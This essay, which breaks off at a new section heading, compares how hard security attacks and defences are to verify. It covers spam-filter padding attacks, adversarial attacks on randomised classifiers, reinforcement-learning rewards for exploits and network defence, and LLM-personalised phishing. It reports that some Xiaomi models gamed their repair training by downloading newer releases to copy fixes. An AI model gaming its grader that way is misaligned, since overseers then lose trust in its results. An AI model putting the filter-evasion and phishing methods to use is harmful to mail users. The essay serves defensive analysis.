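Secrecy can still help a defender for a while. Dritsoula and colleagues simulate a network whose owner counts how often each user opens one valuable server. The owner then secretly starts checking a second sign, the proportion of a user's connections that fail, which tends to be high when someone is scanning for weak points. The owner's payoff rises while the attacker is unaware of the change and falls once the attacker finds out. After both sides have adjusted, the owner is still better off than with one sign alone but has lost much of the initial gain. A defender deciding whether to pay for a new sensor should probably count on the smaller gain, especially as Lowd and Meek showed that attackers can infer some filters by querying them.

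Hiding a rule can increase the defender's errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies decisions such as credit scoring, where applicants change their behaviour to get a better result. It defines the "price of opacity" as the difference in prediction error between a hidden rule and a published one, both designed to withstand gaming. It also gives a condition under which hiding the rule increases that error.

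For example, suppose a lender expects good applicants to pay off some debt before applying, and raises its threshold to allow for this. If applicants don't know the threshold, some good ones will stop just short of it and the lender will turn them down. Spam is different because the office never wants a spammer to succeed. But companies that send receipts and newsletters also try to stay out of the junk folder, and a secret filter may block more of their mail.

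Defenders can also publish only part of the information about a defence. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies this option, which includes releasing a set of rules that might be in use. The warehouse does something similar when it publishes the guard's possible posts but not the one drawn for tonight.

### Attackers who can try again

The figure of 0.75 is an average per night, and the thief can come back. Suppose a thief wants only the goods at A, needs to get in once, and loses nothing by meeting the guard. If the guard is at A three quarters of the time, the thief has a 94% chance of getting in at least once in ten nights. A guard who never left A would keep this thief out but would leave B open. Randomising is better if thieves can take fresh goods every night, and worse if they need only one success and lose nothing by failing.

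Machine-learning defences often face attackers who can keep trying. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that defences whose internals are open to attackers should avoid randomness where possible. They show one way that a randomised defence can be less secure in deployment than a deterministic version. They also find that removing the randomness makes a defence easier to test without weakening one that is truly robust. In Dritsoula and colleagues' model, the penalty for being caught stops an attacker from simply trying again, but someone who resends a request to a chatbot from a new account may face no penalty.

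Goodfellow's objection to deterministic classifiers still applies to spammers, who can send one successful message thousands of times. Randomness limits how often that message gets through. But an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one answer, and randomness gives them a new chance with every request.

Sometimes a developer can remove the randomness with little loss of performance. Some image classifiers add random noise to each picture before labelling it. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a way to draw the noise several times in advance, reuse those draws for every picture, and label each picture by majority vote. It proves that the resulting classifier retains the original's performance. The noise in these classifiers is used to average over many slightly different pictures, so it doesn't need to be unpredictable. The same method would ruin the warehouse's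 defence, because a majority vote over the guard's posts would put the guard at A every night.

### Unknown payoffs and unsolved maximums

The warehouse could calculate its odds because it knew what each route was worth. Suppose it had mistakenly valued the goods at A at 1 instead of 3. It would have split the guard's time equally between A and B and expected to lose 0.5 a night. A thief who knew the true value would have attacked A and taken an average of 1.5 a night, more than the 1 the warehouse would have lost by always keeping the guard at A.

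Attackers and defenders may also value the same outcome differently. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) repeats an earlier argument that minimax models are often too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants to make money, not to reduce a filter's accuracy for its own sake. Suppose a break-in at B would cost the warehouse 5 in damage but still earn the thief only 1. If the warehouse assumed the thief wanted to hurt it as much as possible, it would guard A 37.5% of the time and limit its loss to 1.875. If it were sure the thief wanted only the goods, it could guard A 74% of the time. The thief would then make 0.78 at A and 0.74 at B, so would choose A, and the warehouse would lose 0.78. But a thief who wanted to hurt the warehouse would choose B, and the warehouse would lose 3.7.

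At exactly 75%, the thief would have no reason to prefer one route over the other, and the warehouse would lose either 0.75 or 3.75. Benfield and colleagues assume that in such cases the attacker picks whichever option is worse for the defender. In their experiments on spam and fake reviews, the resulting classifiers predicted later data better than an earlier model that assumed the attacker always had a single best reply.

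All these models require the defender to know something about the attacker's payoffs. Roussillon and Loiseau replace exact knowledge with a list of attacker types and a probability for each, but an attacker who isn't on the list can still surprise the defender, much like route C. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls the usual assumption of common knowledge unrealistic in security and proposes that the defender treat the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain too. This represents the defender's knowledge more accurately, but it loses the guarantee that made the equilibrium mix attractive, because the defence is only as good as the defender's guesses.

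Even when the payoffs and *T* are settled, someone still has to find the worst attack in *T*. The warehouse example has only three numbers to compare, but even a small picture has far too many possible alterations to check one by one. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) proves that a version of the problem, with a set of classifiers and an attacker who may randomise, is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Developers use approximate searches instead. If a search misses the worst attack, the loss looks smaller than it is, and a developer who trains against that search may produce a defence that stops the attacks it finds but few others.

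Randomised classifiers have had this problem in practice. Pinot and colleagues built one and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Under attack it labelled 55% of them correctly, against 42% for a model with ordinary adversarial training (training on attacked images). The attack was an adaptive form of projected gradient descent, which alters an image in small steps, each chosen to increase the classifier's loss.

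Two years later, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that testing with this kind of attack overstates the robustness of defences that pick at random among several classifiers. Under an attack designed for them, these defences were more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained models. The 55% is therefore probably too high. The theorem that some mixture beats any given deterministic classifier can still be true, because it doesn't imply that a particular mixture is good. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a random mixture is never less robust than its worst member, whereas averaging the members' outputs can produce a classifier less robust than all of them. This limits the harm from a badly chosen mixture, but a developer who can't find the worst attack on each member won't know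 how robust the worst member is.

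## Why a successful attack is easier to grade than a successful defence

A developer who searches for the worst attack on a defence and finds one that works knows that the defence can be broken. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the defence holds, because a better search might have succeeded. This difference matters for training as well as testing, since a system that learns by practice needs a grade for every attempt.

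### One success against every failure

A successful attack is easier to establish than a successful defence because an attacker needs only one attempt to work, while a defender needs every feasible attempt to fail. A spammer can show that a filter has failed by pointing to one spam message that reached an inbox. To show by testing that the filter never fails, its operator would have to send it every message that a spammer might write.

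Exhaustive testing works when *A* is small. The owner of a bicycle lock with three dials can try all 1,000 codes in an afternoon and confirm that only one opens it. A mathematical proof can also cover every attempt at once, as it does for the one-time pad. The office can neither test every possible attempt against its filter nor prove that the filter stops them all.

People can observe that a system is insecure, but they cannot establish by observation that an arbitrary system is secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, shows that claims that a precaution is necessary therefore cannot be refuted. If an office drops one of its rules and nothing happens for a year, the attack that the rule was meant to stop may still come. People can learn from a break-in that their precautions were insufficient, but no comparable event would show them that they had too many.

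Within a single break-in, the defender can have the advantage. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that attackers need only one critical flaw but commonly have to take several actions to complete an attack, and each action gives the defender a chance to detect them. If an attack takes ten steps and the defender has an independent 20% chance of noticing each one, the attacker finishes unnoticed only 11% of the time. But an attacker who tries this on 20 companies has a 90% chance of finishing unnoticed at least once.

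### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose the office hires a tester who makes 300 attempts to get past the filter, and all of them fail. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of working, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. Any higher rate would produce 300 failures less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on this tester's success rate is about 1%.

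An upper bound of 1% still allows a success rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 300 further attempts will get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The test result is therefore consistent with both a filter that never fails and one that would almost certainly fail if the tester made another 300 attempts.

More testing helps, but the tester needs far more attempts than the attacker. For the office to claim, on the same basis, that an attacker with 300 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester would have to fail about 17,500 times in a row. For an attacker with a million attempts, the tester would have to fail about 58 million times in a row.

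All these figures apply to one attacker whose attempts are independent and equally likely to work. An attacker who learns from each response gets better as they go, and one with a different method has a different *p*, which the test gives no information about.

### An automatic reward for triggering bugs

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, trains its MiMo-V2.6 models with rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. It uses about 25,000 attempts at a time, which is too many for people to grade. Training on this scale needs an oracle, an automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded.

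Attacks on software often have a clear test of success. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that cyber ranges, isolated networks for practising attacks, suit reinforcement learning well because an exploit either triggers a vulnerability or doesn't.

Even so, the check must be built carefully. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training in which the model receives a program and a description of a known bug, and has to construct an input that triggers it. The bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source software by feeding it vast numbers of unusual inputs and supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases. Checking only that the program crashes isn't enough, because a complex program may have dozens of crashes within reach and the model could earn the reward with any of them.

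Xiaomi's researchers rejected two existing ways to tell the right crash from the wrong ones. The first is to run the input on the program before and after its developers fixed the bug, and accept it if only the old version crashes. But if the fix was incomplete, the new version crashes too and the check rejects a correct answer. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the result. The second is to have a language model judge the input, but its verdicts on the same input varied from one run to the next.

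They instead used a sanitizer, a tool that monitors a running program for memory errors and reports each error's type and location. The model earns the reward only if its crash matches the original report in error type and in the function where the error occurred. This comparison takes little computation and gives the same result every time. The check could still accept a different bug of the same type in the same function, and it doesn't test whether anyone could use the crash to break in. But it provides a precise training signal that is hard to dispute.

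A model can also earn a reward by cheating. When Xiaomi trained its models to repair software, some of them downloaded a newer release of the program and copied the fix. The researchers built a "hack agent" to look for such shortcuts, closed the ones it found, and repeated the process until it found no more. They still audited the model's work during training, in case it found a shortcut the hack agent had missed. Protecting a grader from the model it grades is a form of defence, and here too the evidence of success was that a search found nothing.

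### Rewards for defending a network

A quiet day on a network may mean that the defence is good, that the attacker is unskilled or that nobody attacked. A defender rewarded for every quiet day would earn the same reward in all three cases.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, study this problem in simulated networks, where a program attacks and the trained agent defends by scanning machines, restoring them or setting up decoys. They point out that network defence, unlike chess, has no position in which the defender has won. Most earlier researchers therefore wrote rewards with penalties for many events and actions. Bates and colleagues compared such rewards with simpler ones on networks of 2 to 50 machines. The table shows how many machines the attacker controlled on average after training with each reward.

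| Reward at each step | Machines under the attacker's control |
| --- | --- |
| +1 if the attacker controls none, −1 if it controls all | 2.00 |
| +1 if the attacker controls none | 2.69 |
| −1 for each machine it controls, plus penalties for costly actions | 6.21 |
| −1 for each machine it controls | 6.29 |
| −1 if the attacker controls all | 10.29 |

A defender can therefore learn well from a simple reward, as long as the reward is for keeping the whole network clean. The penalty for losing every machine did worst. Bates and colleagues note that a reward tied to failure becomes rarer as the defence improves and the attacker succeeds less often, which leaves the agent less to learn from. By contrast, an agent learning to attack earns more rewards as it improves.

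These results depend on a simulator that tracks which machines the attacker controls. The owner of a real network would have to detect an intrusion before withholding the reward, so a defender that missed the intrusion would be rewarded as if the network were clean. The researchers' own score also counts machines that the attacker takes and loses within a single step. They acknowledge that this information isn't available outside a simulator.

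Even with complete information, it isn't obvious what to count. In a more realistic simulation with 13 machines, agents trained with the +1 reward lost control of slightly fewer machines on average than agents trained with the simulator's standard reward (1.29 against 1.41). But the attacker disrupted the most important server 0.28 times per episode when facing the +1 agents, compared with 0.03 times when facing the standard agents. An owner who cared mainly about that server would prefer the standard agents.

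A badly chosen reward can also make a useless defence look excellent. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that learns to lock every account. Their review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning for security, *SoK*, found an average of 5.8 methodological problems per paper. More than half of the papers did not fully account for changes in the task over time, most often because they treated the behaviour of other parties, such as the attacker, as fixed.

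The researchers tested how much harm that assumption does in the 13-machine simulation, where a perfect defence scores 0. The simulation includes two scripted attackers. One goes straight for the important server, while the other tries to take over the whole network on the way.

| Attacker used in training | Score against the direct attacker | Score against the roaming attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
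| Direct | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Roaming | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

An agent trained only against the direct attacker does very well against it, but not against the other scripted attacker. Training against both reduces the damage from an unfamiliar attacker, but the agent then does worse against each of the two than an agent trained against that one alone. Neither scripted attacker adapts to the defence, so a real opponent would presumably be harder to defend against.

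### Whether AI learns to attack first

Some people conclude from how AI systems improve that AI will learn to attack before it learns to defend. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that systems improve faster at tasks with good metrics, mainly because a metric allows rapid automated learning, and also because developers adopt it as a target. If a successful exploit provides such a metric and a successful defence doesn't, an extra month of training or a more capable model should help attackers more than defenders.

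In *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, an analyst note from the research firm Futurum, Montenegro (2026) attributes the gap between attack and defence to what people can easily verify. He therefore expects better models to widen the gap about as often as they narrow it, whereas many people assume that defence will catch up as models improve. To confirm that a control works, a defender may need to consider every path an adversary could take, and then wait to see what happens. Montenegro concedes that the attacker's check can only confirm that an attack works, because a failed exploit never proves that a system is safe.

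This mechanism is plausible, but the note doesn't measure how fast AI learns either task. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) doesn't measure this either. It argues that reinforcement learning can teach cyberattacks more easily than other dangerous skills, because a cyberattack needs only a computer, whereas building a biological weapon requires a laboratory. This explains why AI might learn to hack before it learns to make weapons, but not why it would learn attack before defence, since much of network defence also takes place on computers.

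The record up to early 2026 also fits the proposed order poorly. Zhuo and colleagues agree that exploits are easy to grade, but they report that researchers trained agents to repair software before training agents to attack it. Researchers could already grade repairs with the kind of automatic tests that programmers had been writing for decades. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues still described trained attack agents as underexplored, and most attack systems relied on human-designed workflows. Later that year, Xiaomi included bug repair and bug-triggering in one training run.

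The history therefore supports the idea that AI first learns the tasks a computer can grade, but some of those tasks are useful to defenders. For example, the update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%. But most of the repairs in ordinary software training fix faults that no attacker has tried to exploit, so an agent can be good at them without being good at security.

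### Checks that defenders can automate

Montenegro expects defenders to rely more on measures they can verify. A company can check that it has installed a patch and that the old exploit no longer works. If it divides its network into sections, it can test whether a machine in one section can reach a machine in another. It can also require a login method that doesn't depend on a password an employee might give away, so that it removes a whole class of attack instead of having to detect each case.

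Patches are probably the best candidates for automatic grading. Xiaomi uses tests that fail before a repair and pass after it, along with tests that should pass both times, which check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. It runs them eight times to rule out unstable results. But a faulty repair can still pass, so Xiaomi also has one AI agent examine four attempts by another and flag any that passed without meeting the specification. A security patch may block the input used in the test but not a slightly different one. Such incomplete patches were one reason Xiaomi rejected the before-and-after check for its bug-triggering tasks.

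Contests between AI agents, run by Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) in *Cybersecurity AI*, show how much is left over. Two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each had one agent to attack the other team's machine and one to defend its own. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. The 23 matches gave 46 results for each role.

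In Balassone and colleagues' study, whether defence looked easier than attack depended on how they defined a successful defence. Attackers got into the opposing machine in 28.3% of cases, and defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3%. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when the machine's services also had to stay available throughout, partly because agents had broken things that weren't vulnerable. It fell to 15.2% when success also required that nobody got in. Even this figure includes cases in which the attacker never found a flaw, so it partly reflects weak attackers.

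Balassone and colleagues read the stricter results as near-parity because neither rate differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%. But with only 46 results, the data are compatible with anything from a small advantage for defenders to a 30-point advantage for attackers. People also had to redirect some of the agents, and two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the company that makes the software being tested. The drop from 54.3% to 15.2% is more informative than the comparison with attackers because it comes from grading the same defenders more strictly.

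Network barriers and access rules have similar gaps. A scan can confirm that a visitor's laptop can't connect to the accounts server, but it won't find a route that nobody thought to scan. It also can't show whether the person using an authorised laptop is the employee or a thief. A company can test whether its rules work as written, but it still has to decide whether they are the right rules.

Defenders can also use the attacker's oracle. Zhuo and colleagues want them to run attack agents against copies of their own systems, so that each successful exploit identifies something to fix. In training, developers can set the defender's reward for each attack attempt to the negative of the attacker's. They can then train both at once, a method known as self-play.

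*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (Shahid, Ishum and colleagues, 2025) describes a small simulation built on this principle, in which the defender learned first. It was well ahead within 200 episodes, and the attacker never caught up for long. The simulation's rules may explain much of this, because the attacker had to send at least 300 requests to break in, while the defender could set traps and slow down suspicious traffic. Still, the example shows that an attacker doesn't necessarily learn faster just because its attacks are easy to grade.

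This kind of reward covers only the attackers used in training, as McFadden and colleagues' two scripts show. It also leaves out legitimate users. To account for them, Shahid and colleagues gave the defender 100 points for a successful defence but deducted 8 for blocking a normal request and 40 for closing a port, one of the channels users connect through. They had to choose those numbers themselves, because an attack's failure at a closed port doesn't show whether any customers needed that port.

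## How far spammers can change and what it costs them

Mail providers get feedback on their filtering because people complain when spam reaches them. The defender in Shahid and colleagues' simulation had no such feedback. Spam filtering also has a long record, which makes it a good test of the freedom premise, the claim that attackers can change their method and keep their aim. A spammer can rewrite almost everything in a message, but a person still has to be able to read it and act on it, and it has to be sent from somewhere.

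### From keyword rules to padding

Early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", so email programs could discard it by checking the header, as Fawcett recounts in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004). Filters then began to scan the body too, looking for fragments such as "viagra" and "click here". Statistical filters, which researchers first applied to spam in 1998, weigh all the words in a message instead of reacting to one.

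Spammers responded to both kinds of filter by disguising telltale words, writing "v.ia.g.ra" or splitting words with HTML comments, which readers don't see. Some filters now remove the stray punctuation and fake tags before analysing the message, and count them as further evidence of spam. Honest senders rarely write like this, so a disguise that gets past a keyword rule can make a message easier to catch.

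The next trick was padding. Spammers left the pitch alone and added common English words, often placed where the reader would hardly notice them.

Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores more than 3, and that "winner" scores 2.0, "prize" 1.5 and "claim" 1.0. A message containing all three words scores 4.5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "thanks", "attached", "minutes" and "Tuesday", which score −0.5 each, the total falls to 2.5 and the filter lets the message through.

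This padding works until the filter's owner retrains the filter. If each point represents a doubling, as in the office filter, a weight of −0.5 means that a word is about 1.4 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. It might appear in 14% of legitimate messages and 10% of spam. Once padding raises the spam figure to 14% and recipients report the padded messages as spam, retraining gives the word a weight of 0. The table shows the effect on three messages.

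| Message | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam without padding | 4.5 (blocked) | 4.5 (blocked) |
| Spam with four ordinary words | 2.5 (delivered) | 4.5 (blocked) |
| School notice with "winner", "prize" and the same four words | 1.5 (delivered) | 3.5 (blocked) |

A school sends a notice with the minutes of Tuesday's meeting attached and an announcement of who won the raffle. The notice used to pass the spam filter because its ordinary words offset the suspicious ones. Spammers pad their messages with ordinary words for the same reason, and once the filter is retrained to stop counting those words in a message's favour, it blocks both the padded spam and the school's notice.

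### How many innocent words it takes

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how much padding real spam needs. The researchers trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received from 1 to 8 May 2004. One filter was naive Bayes. The other, a maximum entropy filter, also adds up word weights, but with the weights chosen to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Before any attack, it missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. The researchers set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, which looks very high, though they attribute part of it to users' labelling mistakes.

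A spammer who can't test messages has to guess which words will help. Adding random dictionary words hurt the spammer's chances, because so many spammers had already used them. Getting half of the blocked spam through took at least 845 of the most common English words. The best guesses were words common in ordinary English but rare in spam.

A spammer with an account on the service can do much better. They start with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and alter the second a word at a time to make it more like the first. When the filter blocks it, the spammer has a message that is only just spam. They can then test each word in the dictionary by adding it to that message, and any word that gets the message delivered is a good one. With more test messages, they can also find which good words are strongest.

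The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best guess, no testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The filter that was more accurate on ordinary mail was far easier to defeat by testing, because it gave a few words very large weights. A spammer who finds those words needs only a few of them.

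The testing is more worthwhile for spammers when the filter protects more people. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A small office with its own filter may therefore be safer from this attack than a large provider's customers, although the provider has many more reports to learn from.

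The researchers then retrained both filters on half of the test messages, with padding added to the spam, and tried the attack on the other half. Before retraining, padding with the strongest words had cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, or slightly more. However, the simulated spammers kept using their old word lists, so the experiment shows only that retraining works when a filter's owner can retrain it faster than spammers can find new lists. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that owners can do this.

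Another possible defence is to rely on words that a spammer can't guess. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to treat common words as neutral and give more weight to words particular to the recipient. The names of an office's clients and projects would then work a little like a cryptographic key. But this needs plenty of labelled mail from each recipient. Lowd and Meek trained one filter for everybody because most of the Hotmail volunteers had labelled only a few messages.

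### Pictures and senders

In the mid-2000s, many spammers sent their pitch as a picture instead of text. Providers added software that reads text in images, and kept fingerprints of pictures they had already seen. The spammers then tilted the letters and scattered random dots over the background, so that the software misread the text and no two copies matched. But a picture takes more bandwidth to send than a line of text, and a pitch in crooked letters on a speckled background doesn't look very trustworthy.

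Defenders also looked at where mail came from. A provider can record how much spam each server has sent and distrust the worst ones. This can block too much mail. Fawcett describes how spammers in 2002 gained the use of many unprotected machines, mostly in Korea and China, and sent so much spam through them that some internet providers briefly blocked all email from certain Asian countries.

Spammers can get round a record of this kind by moving to new machines or forging a respectable sender's address. Sender authentication, which has three main parts, makes forgery harder. With SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publishes a list of servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiver can check. DMARC lets the owner tell receivers what to do with a message if neither check matches the address the reader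 sees.

A spammer can still register a new domain and pass all three checks, but any complaints will then count against that domain. The spammer can replace it for a few dollars, but a new domain has no reputation, and building a good one takes time.

Large providers also set conditions for sending in bulk. Google's have applied since February 2024 to anyone who sends 5,000 or more emails a day to Gmail accounts, according to Expanded Ramblings' *Gmail Statistics (2026)*. Leave Me Alone, an unsubscribe service, reports that Google requires authentication and advises senders to keep complaints below 0.1% and avoid reaching 0.3%. A spammer can pad a message with any words, but it will still annoy the people who read it, and if all 5,000 messages reach an inbox, 15 complaints are enough to reach 0.3%.

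The links in a message also have to lead somewhere. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* reports that Google checks the reputation of web addresses and how closely they resemble one another. In Ramírez (2026), *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios*, Laurie Richardson, the head of Google's Trust & Safety division, calls the work "a game of volume". The article describes the challenge as recognising patterns of behaviour and the people behind them. Such patterns are harder for a spammer to change than the wording of a message.

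### Studying spam as it arrives

Most early researchers tested their filters on a fixed collection of messages. Fawcett argued in 2004 that this covers only part of the problem. He wanted researchers to study filtering "in vivo", with a filter running on a live account, mail arriving over time and a person reading it. Some of his reasons would apply even if spammers never tried to evade filters.

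The proportion of spam can vary enough to change which of two filters is better. In a month of mail that Fawcett cites, it ranged from 32% to 90% a day. Suppose filter A misses 5% of spam and blocks 0.5% of legitimate mail, while filter B misses 2% and blocks 1%. Each missed spam message adds 1 penalty point, and each blocked legitimate message adds 10. On a day with 90% spam, A gets 50 points per 1,000 messages and B gets 28. On a day with 32% spam, A still gets 50 but B gets 74.

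The subjects of spam also come and go. Fawcett counted words in an archive of spam from 2002 and found that "nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" surged in the same week, with a scam about moving money out of a Nigerian bank account. In April 2003 spammers sent many advertisements for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", but they soon stopped. If a researcher splits a year of mail at random into training and test sets, the filter can learn about a scam from messages sent after the ones it has to classify, which a filter on a live account cannot do.

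Researchers couldn't see the problem in the collections they used, because the messages had no reliable dates. Few people will publish their private mail, so some researchers, including Dalvi and colleagues, used posts from a linguistics mailing list as the legitimate messages. Fawcett notes that others doubted whether such posts resemble the mail most people receive.

He also thought that spammers would eventually find a way round any new kind of filter. He suggested responses that included hiding the filter's methods, deceiving the spammers and releasing updates more quickly. Lowd and Meek partly approximated in vivo testing by using later mail from different users, but the spam in it hadn't been adapted to the retrained filters.

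### What 99.9% means

Spammers' freedom to change does not seem decisive, because filters are not failing. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and that it blocks nearly 10 million spam emails every minute, or about 14 billion a day. If Gmail misses one in a thousand, about 14 million get through daily. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, puts the number of Gmail users at 2.5 billion, so each user would get about one of these messages every six months.

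These are Google's own figures, published without a method. An earlier version of the claim measured something different. In 2015, Google announced that spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in the average Gmail inbox, which Van Allen (2015), in *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*, presented as the share of spam blocked. How closely the two measures match depends on how much of the incoming mail is spam. If the filter blocks nothing legitimate, an inbox that is 0.1% spam means that it has stopped 99.93% of spam when 60% of incoming mail is spam, but 99.1% when only 10% is. Google has put the proportion at 50–70%, according to ITPro, so the two measures are close for Gmail as a whole.

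A bigger difficulty is that Google can count a missed spam message only if a user reports it or Google recognises it later, and people are least likely to report a fraud that has fooled them. The 99.9% figure also leaves out legitimate mail that Gmail blocks by mistake.

Such figures are hard to interpret. Wen also writes that a new language model "blocks 20% more spam than before", but a filter that already stops 99.9% of spam can't stop 20% more of the same mail. The 20% must have a different basis, perhaps a wider definition of spam or a comparison with one older component.

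Still, the filter would be doing well even if Google's figure were far off. If Gmail missed 100 times as much spam as the figure implies, it would still block about 90%, and the average user would get roughly one spam message every two days. User reports are probably an important reason for the filter's success. Wen writes that the new model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than Google could before. He adds that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, though this again counts only scams that people noticed.

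Frequent revision matters too. Wen expects a second wave of attacks each holiday season "as attackers adjust and try new things", and says that Google will adjust with them. According to Google's security paper for business customers, 63% of the malicious documents that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. Many of these changes may be trivial, and they didn't stop Gmail from blocking the documents. None of the published figures shows how much of Gmail's success comes from reports, retraining or the cost of acquiring trusted senders.

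### AI-written spam and phishing

Large language models make it much cheaper to reword a message. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda looked for AI-written text in malicious emails sent between early 2022 and April 2025. They used spam from before the release of ChatGPT as a baseline for human writing, according to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. They estimated that AI was writing at least 51% of spam by the end of the period. Their estimate for business email compromise, in which a fraudster impersonates a colleague or supplier, was 14%.

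The study used emails that Barracuda had detected. It therefore shows that a filter can still catch a great deal of AI-written spam, but it can't show whether AI-written messages were more likely to get past Barracuda.

The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to improve their emails, not to change their strategies. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that some spam consisted of reworded copies of one message, apparently to test which wording got past defences and attracted the most clicks. AI rewording makes the kind of search that Lowd and Meek simulated easier to run. Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (June 2026) reported that Google was suing a suspected Chinese group over spam built with AI's help.

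Personalised phishing is more worrying. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's phishing-awareness training. A program searched the web for each address, and language models turned the results into a profile and then an email. The models ran on the researchers' own machines, and the program read only the first five search results. The click rate was 3.9% for generic phishing emails, 10.0% for the automatically personalised ones and 24.2% for those personalised by hand.

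The automatic emails were less than half as effective as the handmade ones, but they cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. If a person takes ten minutes over each email and earns $12 an hour, each handmade email costs $2, or about $8 per click. An attacker who wants as many clicks as possible for the money would choose the language model.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) points to the same source of the advantage. Language models rated as personalised 87–92% of the emails that two AI systems wrote from social-media data, compared with 8.6% of real phishing emails from an industry archive. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the personal information and less to fluent writing. The ratings cover how the emails read and don't measure whether anyone would fall for them.

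Neither study tested a large provider's filter. Czybik and colleagues assume the attacker sends from a lookalike domain or a hijacked account, and reuses domains to avoid registering too many. A language model can write each recipient a different email for 3 cents, but it doesn't supply a trusted address to send from.

### Why spam has been manageable

Spam filters had several advantages that other defences may lack. Labels are easy to get, because users supply them by pressing a button. Providers can also set up addresses that nobody uses and treat whatever spammers send there as known spam. Some of the users' labels are wrong, as Lowd and Meek found with Hotmail, but there are still enough labels for a filter to learn from.

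Spammers also have to repeat themselves. If the first 1,000 copies of a mailing to 10 million people draw enough complaints, the provider can block the other 99.99%. Language models weaken this defence by making every copy different, though the copies may still share a link or a sender.

One spam message in an inbox usually does little harm. Suppose a spammer sends a million advertisements, and for every 100,000 that reach an inbox, one person buys something that earns the spammer $50. The mailing brings in $500 without a filter, but only 50 cents on average with a filter that blocks 99.9% of the messages, which probably doesn't cover the cost of sending them.

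The same filter does much less to deter a fraudster who takes far more from each victim. WTOP News' *AI is a gold mine for spammers and scammers* (2026) reports that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of over $893 million. That is about $40,000 per complaint, though the figures include scams that didn't use email. If each victim lost that much and the response rate stayed the same, a million emails would still bring in $400 on average after filtering.

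Czybik and colleagues cite a Barracuda study in which spear phishing, the personalised kind, made up only 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches. When an attacker writes a false invoice email for one accountant, the email provider has no earlier copies to learn from, and the accountant may pay before anyone reports it.

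## How quickly malware detectors lose accuracy

Antivirus companies usually learn about a malicious program only after its release, the same delay that helps the invoice fraudster. The lag premise is that attackers change their methods faster than defenders revise theirs. Malware researchers have measured how quickly a detector loses accuracy without updates, and how much of the lost accuracy regular updates recover.

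### Signatures, behaviour and learned classifiers

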